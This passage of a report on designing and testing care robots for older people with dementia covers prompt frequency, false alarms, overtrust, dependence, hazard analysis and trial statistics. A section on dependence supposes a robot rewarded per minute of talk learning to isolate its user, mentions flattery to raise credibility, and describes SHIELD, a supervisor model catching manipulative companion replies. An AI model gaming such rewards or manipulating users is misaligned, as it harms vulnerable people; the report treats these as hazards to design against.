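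Menon and Holthaus suggest that the robot should soften its routine prompts as its credibility approaches the threshold. It could lower its voice, move more slowly, show a message on its screen, or come near and wait for the person to speak first. It could also delay or skip some prompts, but it would still give urgent warnings at full strength. To choose between tasks, the robot would weigh the risk of leaving each one undone against the credibility it would lose by doing it, considering how much credibility it has left.

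This approach depends on someone correctly deciding which prompts are routine. Menon gives offers of food and drink as examples of prompts a robot could omit, but for a frail woman in a heatwave, a reminder to drink may matter more than most warnings. A nurse who knows the resident should therefore list the routine prompts and revise the list when her health changes. Cutting out all friendly behaviour would not work, because a robot that speaks only when something is wrong cannot build credibility.

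### The puzzle experiment

Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance*, tested whether people are more likely to act on a warning from a robot that keeps to social norms. Thirty people, one at a time, solved Sudoku puzzles in a house near a university campus while a wheeled robot moved around them. For 15 participants, the robot greeted them from a normal distance, left enough room when it passed, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" before speaking. For the other 15, it greeted them from too far away, passed too close, came up from behind with its head lowered and said "Hey!". Both groups heard the hazard warnings in the same words.

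The robot warned participants once that the oven was on, twice that power sockets in the kitchen were on, and once that another robot was overheating in the bedroom. The researchers had told participants that they could choose whether to act, and the puzzles gave them a reason to stay seated.

People with the norm-keeping robot tended to respond more often, especially to the second warning about the sockets. When they got up, they almost always dealt with the hazard, whereas some people in the other group went to look but left it alone. Those in the other group who switched off the sockets also took longer on average.

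None of these differences was statistically significant, and Holthaus and colleagues call the result only an indicative trend. Groups of 15 are too small to reliably detect even quite large effects. If good manners raised the share of people who respond from 50% to 80%, a study would need nearly 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The robot's two styles may also have differed less than intended. The researchers report that the norm-keeping robot tended to score better on every questionnaire item, but in their data the other robot averaged slightly higher on warmth (2.79 against 2.70). Because the robot's distance, direction, posture and wording all changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

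Fewer people responded to the second warning about the sockets than to the first. The hazard was minor, and people had heard about it shortly before. In a home, the robot may repeat the same reminder for months.

### How many prompts a day?

An invented example shows how routine prompts can weaken a later warning. Suppose the resident's robot starts with the maximum credibility of 10 and the disengagement threshold is 4. Each routine prompt lowers credibility by 1 point, and each night restores 3 points. The table shows the robot's credibility at the end of each day, assuming it cannot fall below zero.

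| Prompts a day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With five prompts a day, credibility drops to 5 on the first day, recovers to 8 overnight and falls to 3 on the second day. By then she has stopped listening to the robot, even if it warns her about the oven. With three prompts a day, credibility never falls below 7, because it recovers fully each night.

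Four prompts a day would look safe in a three-day trial but fail on the fourth day. In this model, the number of daily prompts she will tolerate indefinitely depends only on how much credibility the robot regains overnight. If the robot makes a better first impression, she will tolerate too many prompts for longer, but not indefinitely.

The robot could also make its prompts less annoying by showing them silently on the screen. If each message used up half a point instead of a whole one, five a day would use up 2.5 points, which would all return overnight. But the resident might miss a silent message, so this would suit an offer of music better than a reminder about an anticoagulant.

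Real credibility will not change by such regular amounts. A prompt she welcomes may raise it, and one remark in front of visitors may lower it more than a week of reminders would. Nobody has an accepted way to measure credibility, so a designer would have to estimate it from her behaviour, such as how often she answers, turns away or tells the robot to be quiet.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a detector that seems very accurate can raise far too many alarms if it checks often enough. Suppose a fall detector checks on the resident every minute, day and night, and has a specificity of 99.9%. Specificity is the share of harmless moments that the detector correctly recognises as harmless. It makes 1,440 checks a day and is wrong in 0.1% of them:

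1,440 × 0.001 = 1.44 false alarms a day

That comes to about 144 false alarms in 100 days. If she falls once in that time and the detector catches it, only one of the 145 alarms is real. To limit false alarms to one a month, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.998%.

False alarms also reduce the robot's credibility. If each one lowers it by 1 point, as a routine prompt does, then three prompts a day plus the false alarms lower it by an average of 4.44 points a day, and it recovers only 3 overnight. The schedule that was safe indefinitely now takes her below the threshold on the third day. A false fall alarm probably annoys her more than an offer of tea, so the real decline could be faster.

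Requiring two alarms in a row before the robot reacts helps less than adding a different kind of evidence, such as a view from another angle or a sensor in the floor. A second alarm would cut false alarms to about one every two years if the detector's errors were independent, but they usually are not. If the detector mistakes a nap on the sofa for a fall, it will probably make the same mistake a minute later, because the person is still lying there. The robot can often gather the other evidence without disturbing the person, and then ask whether they are all right only if it is still unclear whether they fell.

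### After the novelty fades

Many people use a new robot eagerly and then lose interest, so early results can mislead. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 120 studies from 2003 to 2023. It counts a study as long-term if the same people used a robot in more than three sessions over at least three days. This definition is broad because the field has no agreed one, but it includes studies that may have ended while the robot was still a novelty.

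Estimates of how long the novelty period lasts vary. According to the review, Bajones and colleagues assumed that novelty would not wear off within three weeks, while Weiss and colleagues found that people were less attached to Vector, a small home robot, after only two weeks. Bodala and colleagues saw no sign of a novelty effect after five weekly sessions with a robot that taught mindfulness, so either there was none or five weeks was too short for it to fade. Valentine (2026) notes that few of the 120 studies involved vulnerable people.

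Evidence from homes suggests that usefulness matters more than novelty. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in which people used health robots at home for between two days and four years. Interest often fell as people learned what the robot could do. Novelty encouraged use in 14 of the studies, and perceived usefulness did in 36. Poor performance, such as misheard speech, lost connections and navigation problems, discouraged use in 23. These figures count the studies that mentioned each factor and do not measure how strong its effect was.

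Being in a study can itself keep people using a robot. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found this in five studies. In seven studies, carers or researchers encouraged or told people to use the robot. A household that buys a robot may have nobody to do that.

But people can keep using a simple robot for a long time. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Case report*, followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. Each had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp, at home for 18 months. Four wanted to keep it afterwards. The table shows their scores on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, where higher means lonelier.

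| Participant | Before | 4 months | 18 months | Wanted to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 48 | Yes |
| 2 | 39 | 44 | 35 | Yes |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 33 | Yes |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 45 | Yes |
| 5 | 34 | 22 | 26 | No |

Nagata and colleagues found no consistent psychological improvement. All five women were less lonely at 18 months than at the start, but two of them by only two or three points, and depression scores rose in three. The study had no comparison group and overlapped with the pandemic. The women had already used the robot for two to five months, and the researchers then took it away for two months before recording the starting scores, so some of the loneliness at the start may have come from losing the robot.

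The study also shows that people who want to keep a robot don't always benefit from it, and those who benefit don't always want to keep it. Participant 5 had the second-largest fall in loneliness but turned the robot down because its conversation was repetitive. Participant 1 wanted to keep it although her depression score had risen from 6 to 11 out of 15, an increase her clinicians attributed to kidney disease.

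The women mostly valued small, predictable exchanges. The robot greeted them and told them the date and the weather, and one woman said this gave her day a rhythm. Participants and carers complained most about slow, irrelevant or repetitive replies. Nagata and colleagues conclude that smoother conversation would probably help more than a long list of new skills.

Other trials also suggest that people can keep using a robot after its emotional benefit has faded, or even if it never had one. Nagata and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues on Hyodol, the talking doll, in which users' depression had improved at three months but the improvement was no longer evident at six. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received a care robot. Loneliness and depression improved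 more in the robot group, but the study lasted only two months.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, Rebola and Malle (2021) gave 19 older people a robotic pet for six months and found no fall in loneliness or depression. The participants had shown little of either at the start, so neither could fall much. A care service that hands out robots to reduce loneliness should first find out whether the recipients are lonely.

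### What personalisation and memory add

Personalisation can mean using a person's name, choosing topics they like or learning their routine. In Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review, robots that could learn and adapt encouraged use in seven studies, and personalised content encouraged it in five. Lack of customisation discouraged it in another five.

However, Laban, Spitale and colleagues (2025) conclude from their work with robots that support wellbeing that a robot can sometimes have positive effects without personalization. This fits what happened with RoBoHoN, since the weather forecast does not need to be personal. Conversation probably gains more from personalization, because someone who talks to a robot every day will notice if it asks the same question each time.

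Memory lets a robot continue yesterday's conversation instead of starting again, and its absence can be hurtful. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who told a voice assistant that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. The assistant replied, "I don't know how to help with that". Systems built on language models can do much better, but people also expect more of them. A former English teacher said one system discussed her book like a student who had read only a study guide.

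A robot that remembers what a resident tells it can bring up details that are outdated or private. If the resident's sister dies and nobody updates the robot, it may suggest phoning her. If the resident mentions a money worry in March, she may not want the robot to raise it in front of her daughter in June. The robot should show her in plain words what it has stored and let her delete it. As her dementia progresses, she may need help with this from someone she has chosen.

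Small signs of continuity can matter as much as remembered facts. When Nagata and colleagues replaced one woman's robot, the count of days since its first use restarted. This confused her, because the robot looked the same but no longer seemed to share their history. Copying the old count to the new robot would have avoided the problem.

Surprises can also revive interest. Unexpected behaviour did so in four of the studies Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, while three stressed the need to balance it with predictability. The resident's robot should surprise her only in what it says. It can tell her a new story every evening, but it should always stop in the same place in the hallway, because an unexpected movement there could make her fall.

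### When people trust the robot too much

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes the best-known demonstration. A robot led people to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants, including those who had just seen the robot make mistakes, followed its directions instead of leaving by the door they had come in through.

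The experiment is a decade old and tested a single emergency with people who had just met the robot. Some may have guessed that the fire was not real. It still shows that a visible mistake does not always make people cautious, so designers cannot count on residents to learn when to doubt a robot by seeing its errors.

In a home, overtrust is more likely to develop gradually. Suppose a resident forgets to turn off the oven on 5% of evenings. A robot that notices and gets her to turn it off nine times out of ten would cut that to 0.5% if her habits stayed the same. But if she came to rely on the robot and forgot on 60% of evenings, the oven would stay on during 6% of them. She would be worse off than without the robot once she forgot on more than 50% of evenings. The robot is equally accurate in both cases, so testing its detector alone would not reveal the change.

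Politeness could make this worse. One explanation Holthaus and colleagues offer for their puzzle result is that people trusted the well-mannered robot's judgement over their own. That deference is useful when the robot is right that the oven is on, but if it is wrong about whether she has taken her tablets, she could miss a dose or take it twice.

Menon and Holthaus argue that a highly credible robot has also communicated what it can do, which reduces the risk of overtrust. When the resident asks whether the oven is off, the robot should therefore say "I can't see the oven from here" and never guess. She also needs to know when the robot is not watching. If it loses its connection, it could show this on its screen and tell her daughter, since the resident may forget a spoken notice. An oven that turns itself off after an hour would protect her whether or not she trusts the robot.

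### Dependence and robots rewarded for time spent

Dependence means reliance that harms a person's other relationships, abilities or health. For example, a resident might stop making her own tea although she still could, or turn down a lunch invitation to stay with the robot. Relying on a robot every day is not necessarily harmful. Henry Evans can do more because he relies on Stretch.

Most research on emotional dependence concerns text chatbots. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that links intensive use of AI companions to lower wellbeing, especially in people with small social networks. The link doesn't establish that intensive use lowers wellbeing, because unhappy people may turn to a companion more often. Nor does a robot inevitably replace human contact. In Nagata and colleagues' study, one woman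 talked more at home with the robot while also going to day care more often and seeing more of her family.

The reward a developer chooses can make a robot more likely to replace human contact. Suppose its software learns from experience and earns one point for each minute of conversation. It can suggest that the resident phone her sister, which ends the robot's conversation after two minutes, or start another story, which lasts twenty. The story earns 18 more points, so the software will learn to tell it, even though nobody programmed it to isolate the resident.

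Rewarding the robot for making its credibility as high as possible could cause the same problem, since flattery might be a very effective way to do that. A safer design would treat the disengagement threshold as a minimum, rewarding the robot for staying comfortably above it but not for going higher. Developers can also cap how long the robot talks each day, let it end a conversation, and forbid lines that make the user feel guilty for leaving.

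Ben-Zion and colleagues point out that many companion companies have business models that depend on high engagement, so they may resist safeguards that limit it. A public programme that pays for a robot could change that incentive by writing these limits into its contract and refusing to pay by the minute.

### SHIELD: a second model that watches for manipulation

Ben-Zion and colleagues built a supervisor called SHIELD to catch unhealthy patterns before they lead to serious harm. It consists of a language model with written instructions. It reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either does nothing or adds a warning. It looks for five kinds of problem:

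- encouraging emotional over-attachment, for example by claiming real feelings
- violations of consent or of the boundary between person and machine
- role play that involves abuse, violence or crime
- manipulation or guilt that keeps the user talking
- encouraging the user to withdraw from other people

The researchers used language models to help write 100 test prompts: 18 for each kind of problem and 10 ordinary technical questions. Five models from 2025 answered them, and a psychotherapist on the team judged the replies. Of 498 usable conversations, 64 (12.9%) contained an inappropriate reply. SHIELD caught 38 of these, which reduced the share to 5.2%. It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 434 acceptable conversations (about 5%).

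SHIELD left an undetected problem in 5.2% of conversations when its instructions fully defined the five problems, and in 9.0% when the instructions only named them. When the researchers tried Llama Guard 4, a safety model, as the supervisor, it caught none of the problems.

In ordinary use, a larger share of SHIELD's warnings would probably be false, because many of the test prompts were meant to provoke bad replies. If only 1% of a robot's replies were inappropriate and SHIELD misclassified appropriate and inappropriate replies at the same rates as in the test, about one warning in ten would be correct, compared with nearly two in three in the test.

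The test also used single exchanges in text, and the prompts did not come from real users. Dependence develops over months, often through remarks that are harmless on their own. "I enjoyed our chat" is pleasant to hear once, but if the robot says it every time the resident gets up to leave, she may start to feel she is letting it down. To detect this, a supervisor would need to compare conversations across weeks and know whether the resident is seeing fewer people.

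A spoken version would also need a different design. SHIELD shows its warning beside the reply, but a robot that says something manipulative and then warns the listener about it would confuse many people with dementia. The supervisor should check the reply before the robot speaks and replace it if necessary. This would delay every answer, and slow answers were already among the main complaints about RoBoHoN.

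### What to measure instead of minutes

Counting interactions can make a failing system look popular, because each attempt to sort out a problem adds to the count. Zubatiy and colleagues looked back on eight years of studies with voice assistants, which raise the same problem as talking robots. In one study, seven pairs, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, used an assistant for medication reminders over 20 weeks. About 38% of all interactions came from misunderstandings. People repeated themselves, rephrased, or asked why the assistant had reminded them when they thought they had already taken the medicine.

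Silence can also be mistaken for disengagement. In Zubatiy and colleagues' current study, an assistant called Robin speaks twice a day at times the user has chosen. If it gives the weather and the day's activities and the user says nothing, the log records no response. The user may have heard all they needed, or they may have been in another room. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" For her, success might mean hardly interacting with Robin.

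The 60 uses a day in Washington's ElliQ pilot are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people were doing and what happened in the rest of their lives. Zubatiy and colleagues recommend prioritizing what users say over usage figures, and now talk to participants every week instead of waiting until the end of the study. A few other measures would help detect both disengagement and dependence in the resident.

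| What to record | What would cause concern |
|---|---|
| Safety warnings she acts on, and how fast | She ignores them or silences the robot |
| Exchanges that repeat or correct earlier ones | Their share grows |
| Calls, visits and outings each week | They fall after the robot arrives |
| Tasks she does herself | She gives up ones she can still do safely |
| What happens on a day without the robot | She is distressed, or misses meals or tablets |

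Serious warnings are rare, so it may take years to learn how reliably she responds to them. Staging false emergencies would teach her to ignore real ones. It is more practical to watch how she responds to minor warnings, such as one about an open fridge door, for early signs that she is becoming less responsive. The puzzle experiment suggests that people may stop responding to minor hazards first.

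The other measures need a record from before the robot arrived, because the user may already have been going out less for some other reason, such as a bad hip. They can also become intrusive. A robot that logs every visitor may reveal more to the family than the user wants, whereas a nurse can ask the user each month whom they have seen.

### Taking the robot away

Every robot leaves eventually, because a trial ends, the machine breaks or the person's needs change. *Living with a robot at home* reports that residents in a Canadian study felt differently about losing a robot they had used for video calls with relatives. One said, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." Another had also enjoyed the calls but did not expect to miss the robot, because he still had a phone beside his bed and was used to dialling.

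The second man's phone suggests that the household should keep regularly using an ordinary method for each task the robot does. If the resident calls her sister through the robot on weekdays, she could use the phone on Sundays. A paper calendar and a pill organiser can stay on the kitchen table. That leaves her less to relearn when the robot goes, at an age when learning may be hard.

Nagata and colleagues call for an exit plan in any long-term deployment. Some of their participants seemed attached to the robot. One woman had made it a cushion, and another kept a cooling pack beside it after it remarked on the heat. The plan should start before the robot arrives, by telling the person clearly when it may leave and who will visit afterwards. Near the end, carers can shorten the robot's hours over several weeks and watch how the person copes. They may have to explain its absence more than once,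 as the person may look for it again the next morning.

Short planned breaks during normal use can show how hard the final withdrawal would be. If the robot is off every Wednesday and a user still has a pleasant day, she probably isn't dependent on it. Someone must cover the robot's safety functions on those days. The breaks would be wrong for a person like Evans, who would lose the use of his surroundings.

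### When the maker shuts down

When a robot's maker fails, users can lose the robot with no plan for ending its use. Jibo, a talking table-top robot for families, went on sale in 2017 for $899. The company ran out of money the following year, and in 2019 the robots told their owners that the servers behind them would soon go offline. Another robot, Moxie, helped children practise social and emotional skills. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie needed remote servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to explain to their children that it might soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from their own computer.

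Many care robots depend on remote servers. RoBoHoN, for example, uses Sharp's servers to recognise speech, so it could not hold a conversation without them. If the servers behind the resident's robot stopped, she would lose both a companion and her seven o'clock reminder to take her tablet. With memory loss, she might not notice that the reminder was missing.

A buyer can reduce this risk by asking which functions still work when the robot can't connect to its maker. Reminders, stored instructions and a direct emergency call need little computing power and can run on the robot itself. A contract can require the maker to give several months' notice of a shutdown, provide a copy of the resident's medication schedule and settings in a format another device can read, and release the software if the company fails. Before signing, the buyer can disconnect the robot from the internet for an evening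 and check whether it still gives scheduled reminders.

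## Analysing hazards and testing a care robot

Disconnecting a robot for an evening tests only one failure, so the team also needs a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for failures the buyer may not have thought of. Makers are often legally required to assess risks, but the team also needs the analysis to decide what the trials should test. The team should do it before any trial with users and repeat it when the robot, the home or the user changes.

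### Describing the user, the home and the misuse

The analysis starts with a written description of who will use the robot, where and for what. For the 84-year-old resident, it would include her unsteady walk, her mild dementia, the hallway, the anticoagulant among her tablets and the daughter who phones most evenings. It should also list foreseeable misuse, which is predictable behaviour that the maker never intended. She may lean on the robot's mast, hang a cardigan over its camera, unplug it to use the vacuum cleaner, or say that she has taken her tablets to stop it talking.

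The team then writes out the task step by step, with people who do it or depend on it. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* for MammoBot, a two-armed robot. It supports women with weak upper bodies during a breast X-ray, when staff can't hold them because of the radiation. Radiographers, engineers and a spinal injury charity helped divide the session into eight stages and set conditions for moving from one to the next. For example, the robot may not move its arms until it has detected the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved the planned movement.

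### Finding the hazards

Older methods examine a design piece by piece. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts list every part, identify how it could fail and trace what would follow. In a medicine reminder, the speaker could break, the clock could be wrong, or the sensor in the tablet dispenser could stick. A related method, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), applies five guide words to each step of a task: omission, commission, early, late and value. Omission means the robot does nothing when it should act, and commission means it acts without cause. Value means it gets a fact or quantity wrong, such as the dose.

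System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works. The analyst draws each controller, what it controls and the feedback it receives, then looks for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, harmful when given, too early or late, or too short or long. Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur. The cause is often missing or misleading feedback.

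Suppose the daughter phones at 6:55 to remind her mother to take her tablets, and the mother takes them from a spare box in the kitchen. At 7:00 the robot reminds her, and she takes a second dose from the dispenser. No part failed, so a list of part failures would not include this double dose. A control diagram would show two controllers, the daughter and the robot, giving the same command with no feedback between them. It would also show that the dispenser can detect when tablets leave it but not whether the mother swallows them.

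In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) used both SHARD and STPA on one robot. SHARD, combined with flow diagrams, identified 105 hazards from robot errors, and STPA identified 41 from user errors. These counts don't show which method is better, because the researchers applied each to a different kind of error. Both methods missed harm to nearby pets or relatives, and effects that build up over months. The researchers suggest adding the guide word "periodically", so that analysts consider the effects of the robot repeating a helpful action, such as the person coming to depend on it.

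Many of MammoBot's hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread states rather than broken parts. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within a second. A fast response is dangerous if the patient is not ready, so this limit now applies only once the safety conditions hold.

Emotional harm gets less attention than physical harm. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Hazard analysis methods don't require this focus. *E-LENS* (2025) points out that STPA defines loss broadly, so a team could list humiliation as a loss alongside a broken hip.

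In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted guide words to look for ethical hazards in a household robot. One of its functions was to offer a video call when it judged that the user was lonely. Using the guide word "more", they found that a user could hear this offer so often that she starts to doubt her own feelings. They also listed a medicine reminder but did not have time to analyse it. The five participants were the researchers themselves, so the exercise shows that the method can uncover such hazards, but it does not show which ones older people would fear most.

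### The resident's medicine reminder

The table applies the five kinds of error from the start of this report to the resident's seven o'clock reminder. The likelihoods assume no countermeasures and are invented starting guesses, which the team would replace with trial results.

| Error | What happens | Severity | Likelihood | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | She says "I've had it", meaning her tea, and the robot records a dose | High | Monthly | Never record a dose from speech alone |
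| Wrong moment | The robot speaks as she turns in the hallway, and she falls | High | Yearly | Wait until she is sitting down |
| Wrong manner | The robot says "You forgot again" in front of a visitor, and she feels ashamed and starts to doubt her memory | Medium (emotional) | Weekly | Use neutral wording and wait until she is alone |
| Missed need | The connection fails and she gets no reminder | High | Twice a year | Store the schedule on the robot and add an alarm to the dispenser |
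| False alarm | The robot reminds her after she has taken the tablets, and she takes more | High | Monthly | Lock the dispenser until the next dose is due |

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues rate discomfort as "low", minor injuries such as bruises as "medium" and serious injuries as "high". Emotional harm has no comparable scale. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) treats how to measure emotional harm and how much of it people should tolerate as open research questions. In this case, the team could define "medium" emotional harm as distress that lasts into the next day or makes her give up something she enjoys.

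Delgado Bellamy and colleagues also have a level below "low", called "annoyance", for errors that only delay or distract the user. A team should not ignore these errors, because frequent annoyance lowers the robot's social credibility.

Countermeasures need analysis too. If the robot waits until she sits down to remind her, and she is on her feet all evening, it never reminds her, so it needs a cut-off time after which it alerts her daughter. If she drops a tablet, the locked dispenser will not release another, so she needs a number to call.

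### Testing in stages

Testing should begin where mistakes hurt nobody and move closer to ordinary life as the robot passes each stage.

In simulation, a team can run a thousand hallway encounters overnight, including falls. Simulators are often too optimistic, however. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot:

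estimated success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot hands over a cup successfully in 95% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, the simulated robot succeeds 47 times and the real one 42 times. The real success rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the method corrects the estimate from 95% to 85%. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, but it gave no reduction when the simulator was too inaccurate. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), combining simulated and real results helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. The method estimates average success, and a rare injury may never occur in 50 pairs.

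The next step for robots that touch or support people is testing with mannequins. Stefanakos and colleagues used a 50-kilogram mannequin with force sensors and confirmed that MammoBot needed two arms, able to carry 8 to 14 kilograms. Testers could let a similar mannequin fall against the mast of the resident's robot to check whether the robot tips over, but this would not show how the resident reacts when startled.

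In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls the robot, so a team can try out a behaviour before writing the software for it. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) used such studies to compare design choices. For the reminder, the operator could try giving it at different times and in different words. An operator who understands mumbled speech that the robot might not understand makes the design look better than it is, so the operator should receive only what the robot's sensors pick up and respond with a realistic delay. The team must also explain the deception afterwards, and someone with dementia may forget the explanation.

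In supervised use, real users try the real software while someone stands ready to step in. The team should count each intervention as an error the robot would have made alone. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes testing a robot arm with 24 disabled people over four days at a trade fair. Noise, changing light, interruptions and poor wireless connections caused problems that would not have appeared in a quiet laboratory.

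Testing a robot at home reveals problems that have little to do with its skills, such as irregular use. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) gave nine people with dementia a robot that leads memory and conversation exercises. Each person had it at home for a week and was meant to use it daily, but they used it on only 26 of the combined 63 days.

| Reason for a missed session | Sessions |
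|---|---|
| Carer unavailable | 10 |
| Technical failure, such as lost power or internet | 8 |
| Lost interest | 7 |
| Difficulty with the tablet computer | 6 |
| Other plans | 6 |

One woman could not make the swiping movement needed to unlock the tablet. A 98-year-old man relied on a carer to start the sessions and completed none. The average usability score was good, at 80.8 out of 100, but it covered only six of the nine participants, and he was not among them.

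### What a clean record proves

Suppose the resident's robot completes 300 supervised actions without a harmful error. As with FEAST's deliveries, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% gives the highest error rate p that n clean trials have not ruled out at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the general formula:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. At 20 actions a day, that would still allow one harmful error every five days.

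The robot performs 7,300 actions a year, so to show that it makes fewer than one harmful error a year, the team has to bring the limit on its rate of harmful errors down to one in 7,300. That takes about 3 × 7,300, or 21,900, trials without a harmful error, which is three years of use for one robot. If one harmful error occurs during these trials, the team needs about 34,600 trials in total.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test would show no failures at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the robot is safe.

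The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and *Physical AI* warns that a shared setting or operator can make robot trials depend on each other. Suppose one user in ten grabs the robot's mast when startled. A study with ten people has a 35% chance of including nobody who does this (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Having each person repeat the task 2,000 times does not reduce that chance, so adding people matters more than adding repetitions.

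### What can stand in for thousands of trials

A simple safety device can reduce the number of trials the complicated software needs. Zhao and colleagues, who write about self-driving cars, point out that engineers can use conventional methods to verify such devices if the devices don't use machine learning. The lock on the dispenser is an example. If the robot wrongly prompts a second dose once in 100 evenings and the lock fails once in 1,000, she would get a double dose from the dispenser about once in 100,000 evenings. This holds only if the two failures are unrelated. A power cut that erases the robot's record and opens the lock would cause both failures at once, so the lock should stay shut without power.

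Earlier evidence, such as the record of similar devices, can also count. Suppose it justifies 90% confidence that the robot's harmful error rate is at most one in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, makes the worst-case assumption that the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit of one in 7,300. About 5,900 trials without a harmful error then raise the confidence that the rate is within the limit to 95%. If the assessors start only 50% confident, they need about 23,200 such trials, so weak earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

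A maker can also release the robot gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how companies introduce a new type of self-driving car on a small scale and expand if nothing unexpected happens. A care robot could go to ten homes for three months, with someone on call, and then to a hundred. This limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, but the first ten households take more of the risk and should know that.

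If the evidence is still too weak, the maker can limit what the robot does. For example, keeping it parked while the resident is standing or walking would prevent many of the robot actions that could make her fall.

### Who takes part and who is missing

Even a large trial provides little evidence about people unlike its participants. According to Nanavati and colleagues, nearly half of the user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability the robot is meant to assist. Disabled people are harder to recruit, partly because they are underrepresented among the college students whom researchers often use. They may also need to arrange a carer and a suitable vehicle to reach a laboratory. Testing E2-CARE with young adults was therefore not unusual. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on human-robot interaction, found that only 18.1% of studies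 reported whether participants had a disability.

Studies of dementia mostly include people with milder symptoms. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) covers 26 studies with 558 participants, but only 14 studies reported how severe the dementia was. In those, 57% of participants had mild dementia and 13% had severe. Carers can also outnumber the people they care for in studies. The review *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* covers 320 carers and 284 older adults with cognitive impairment.

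Some studies exclude people whom a robot might put at risk. *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, a dementia trial, required participants to have unimpaired mobility, sight and hearing, so the resident's unsteady walk might have excluded her. *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital*, a planned test of a robot receptionist, accepts only patients with full cognitive abilities.

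*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* recruited 41 older people at a Paris hospital but analysed only 28. Some of the other 13 had refused to engage with the robot or had experienced a malfunction, so the results leave out people for whom it worked badly.

Bringing the robot to people removes some of these barriers. Nanavati and colleagues recommend combining short tests with many people and long-term work with a few. By working with one user for a long time, they learned that the strength of a person's voice can change from day to day, which affects speech recognition. A single session would not reveal this change.

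### What safety means to residents and carers

A trial also needs a definition of harm, and engineers may make it too narrow. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people at a care home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. The group consisted of five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

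All the groups worried that residents might fall on the way. A therapist wanted residents to be able to lean on the robot, because people often stop and say they feel dizzy. The example resident's robot tips over under a fairly light pull, so its designers must expect residents to misuse it by leaning on it. Residents wanted a robot to overtake them on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal, because being startled could endanger them.

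Caregivers, therapists and relatives considered feeling secure part of safety. One relative wanted the robot to give the impression that it knows where it is going. That would reassure a resident but would be dangerous if the robot were lost, so a test should check that the robot signals when it doesn't know the way.

The participants agreed that residents may refuse therapy, although everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage them first. They disagreed about residents walking back alone. Some residents wanted to, but a caregiver said that safety comes first because some residents cannot judge the danger. Before setting a pass mark, the team has to decide with each resident how much risk of falling is worth an independent walk, and record who made the decision, because no trial can answer that question.

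### Monitoring after release

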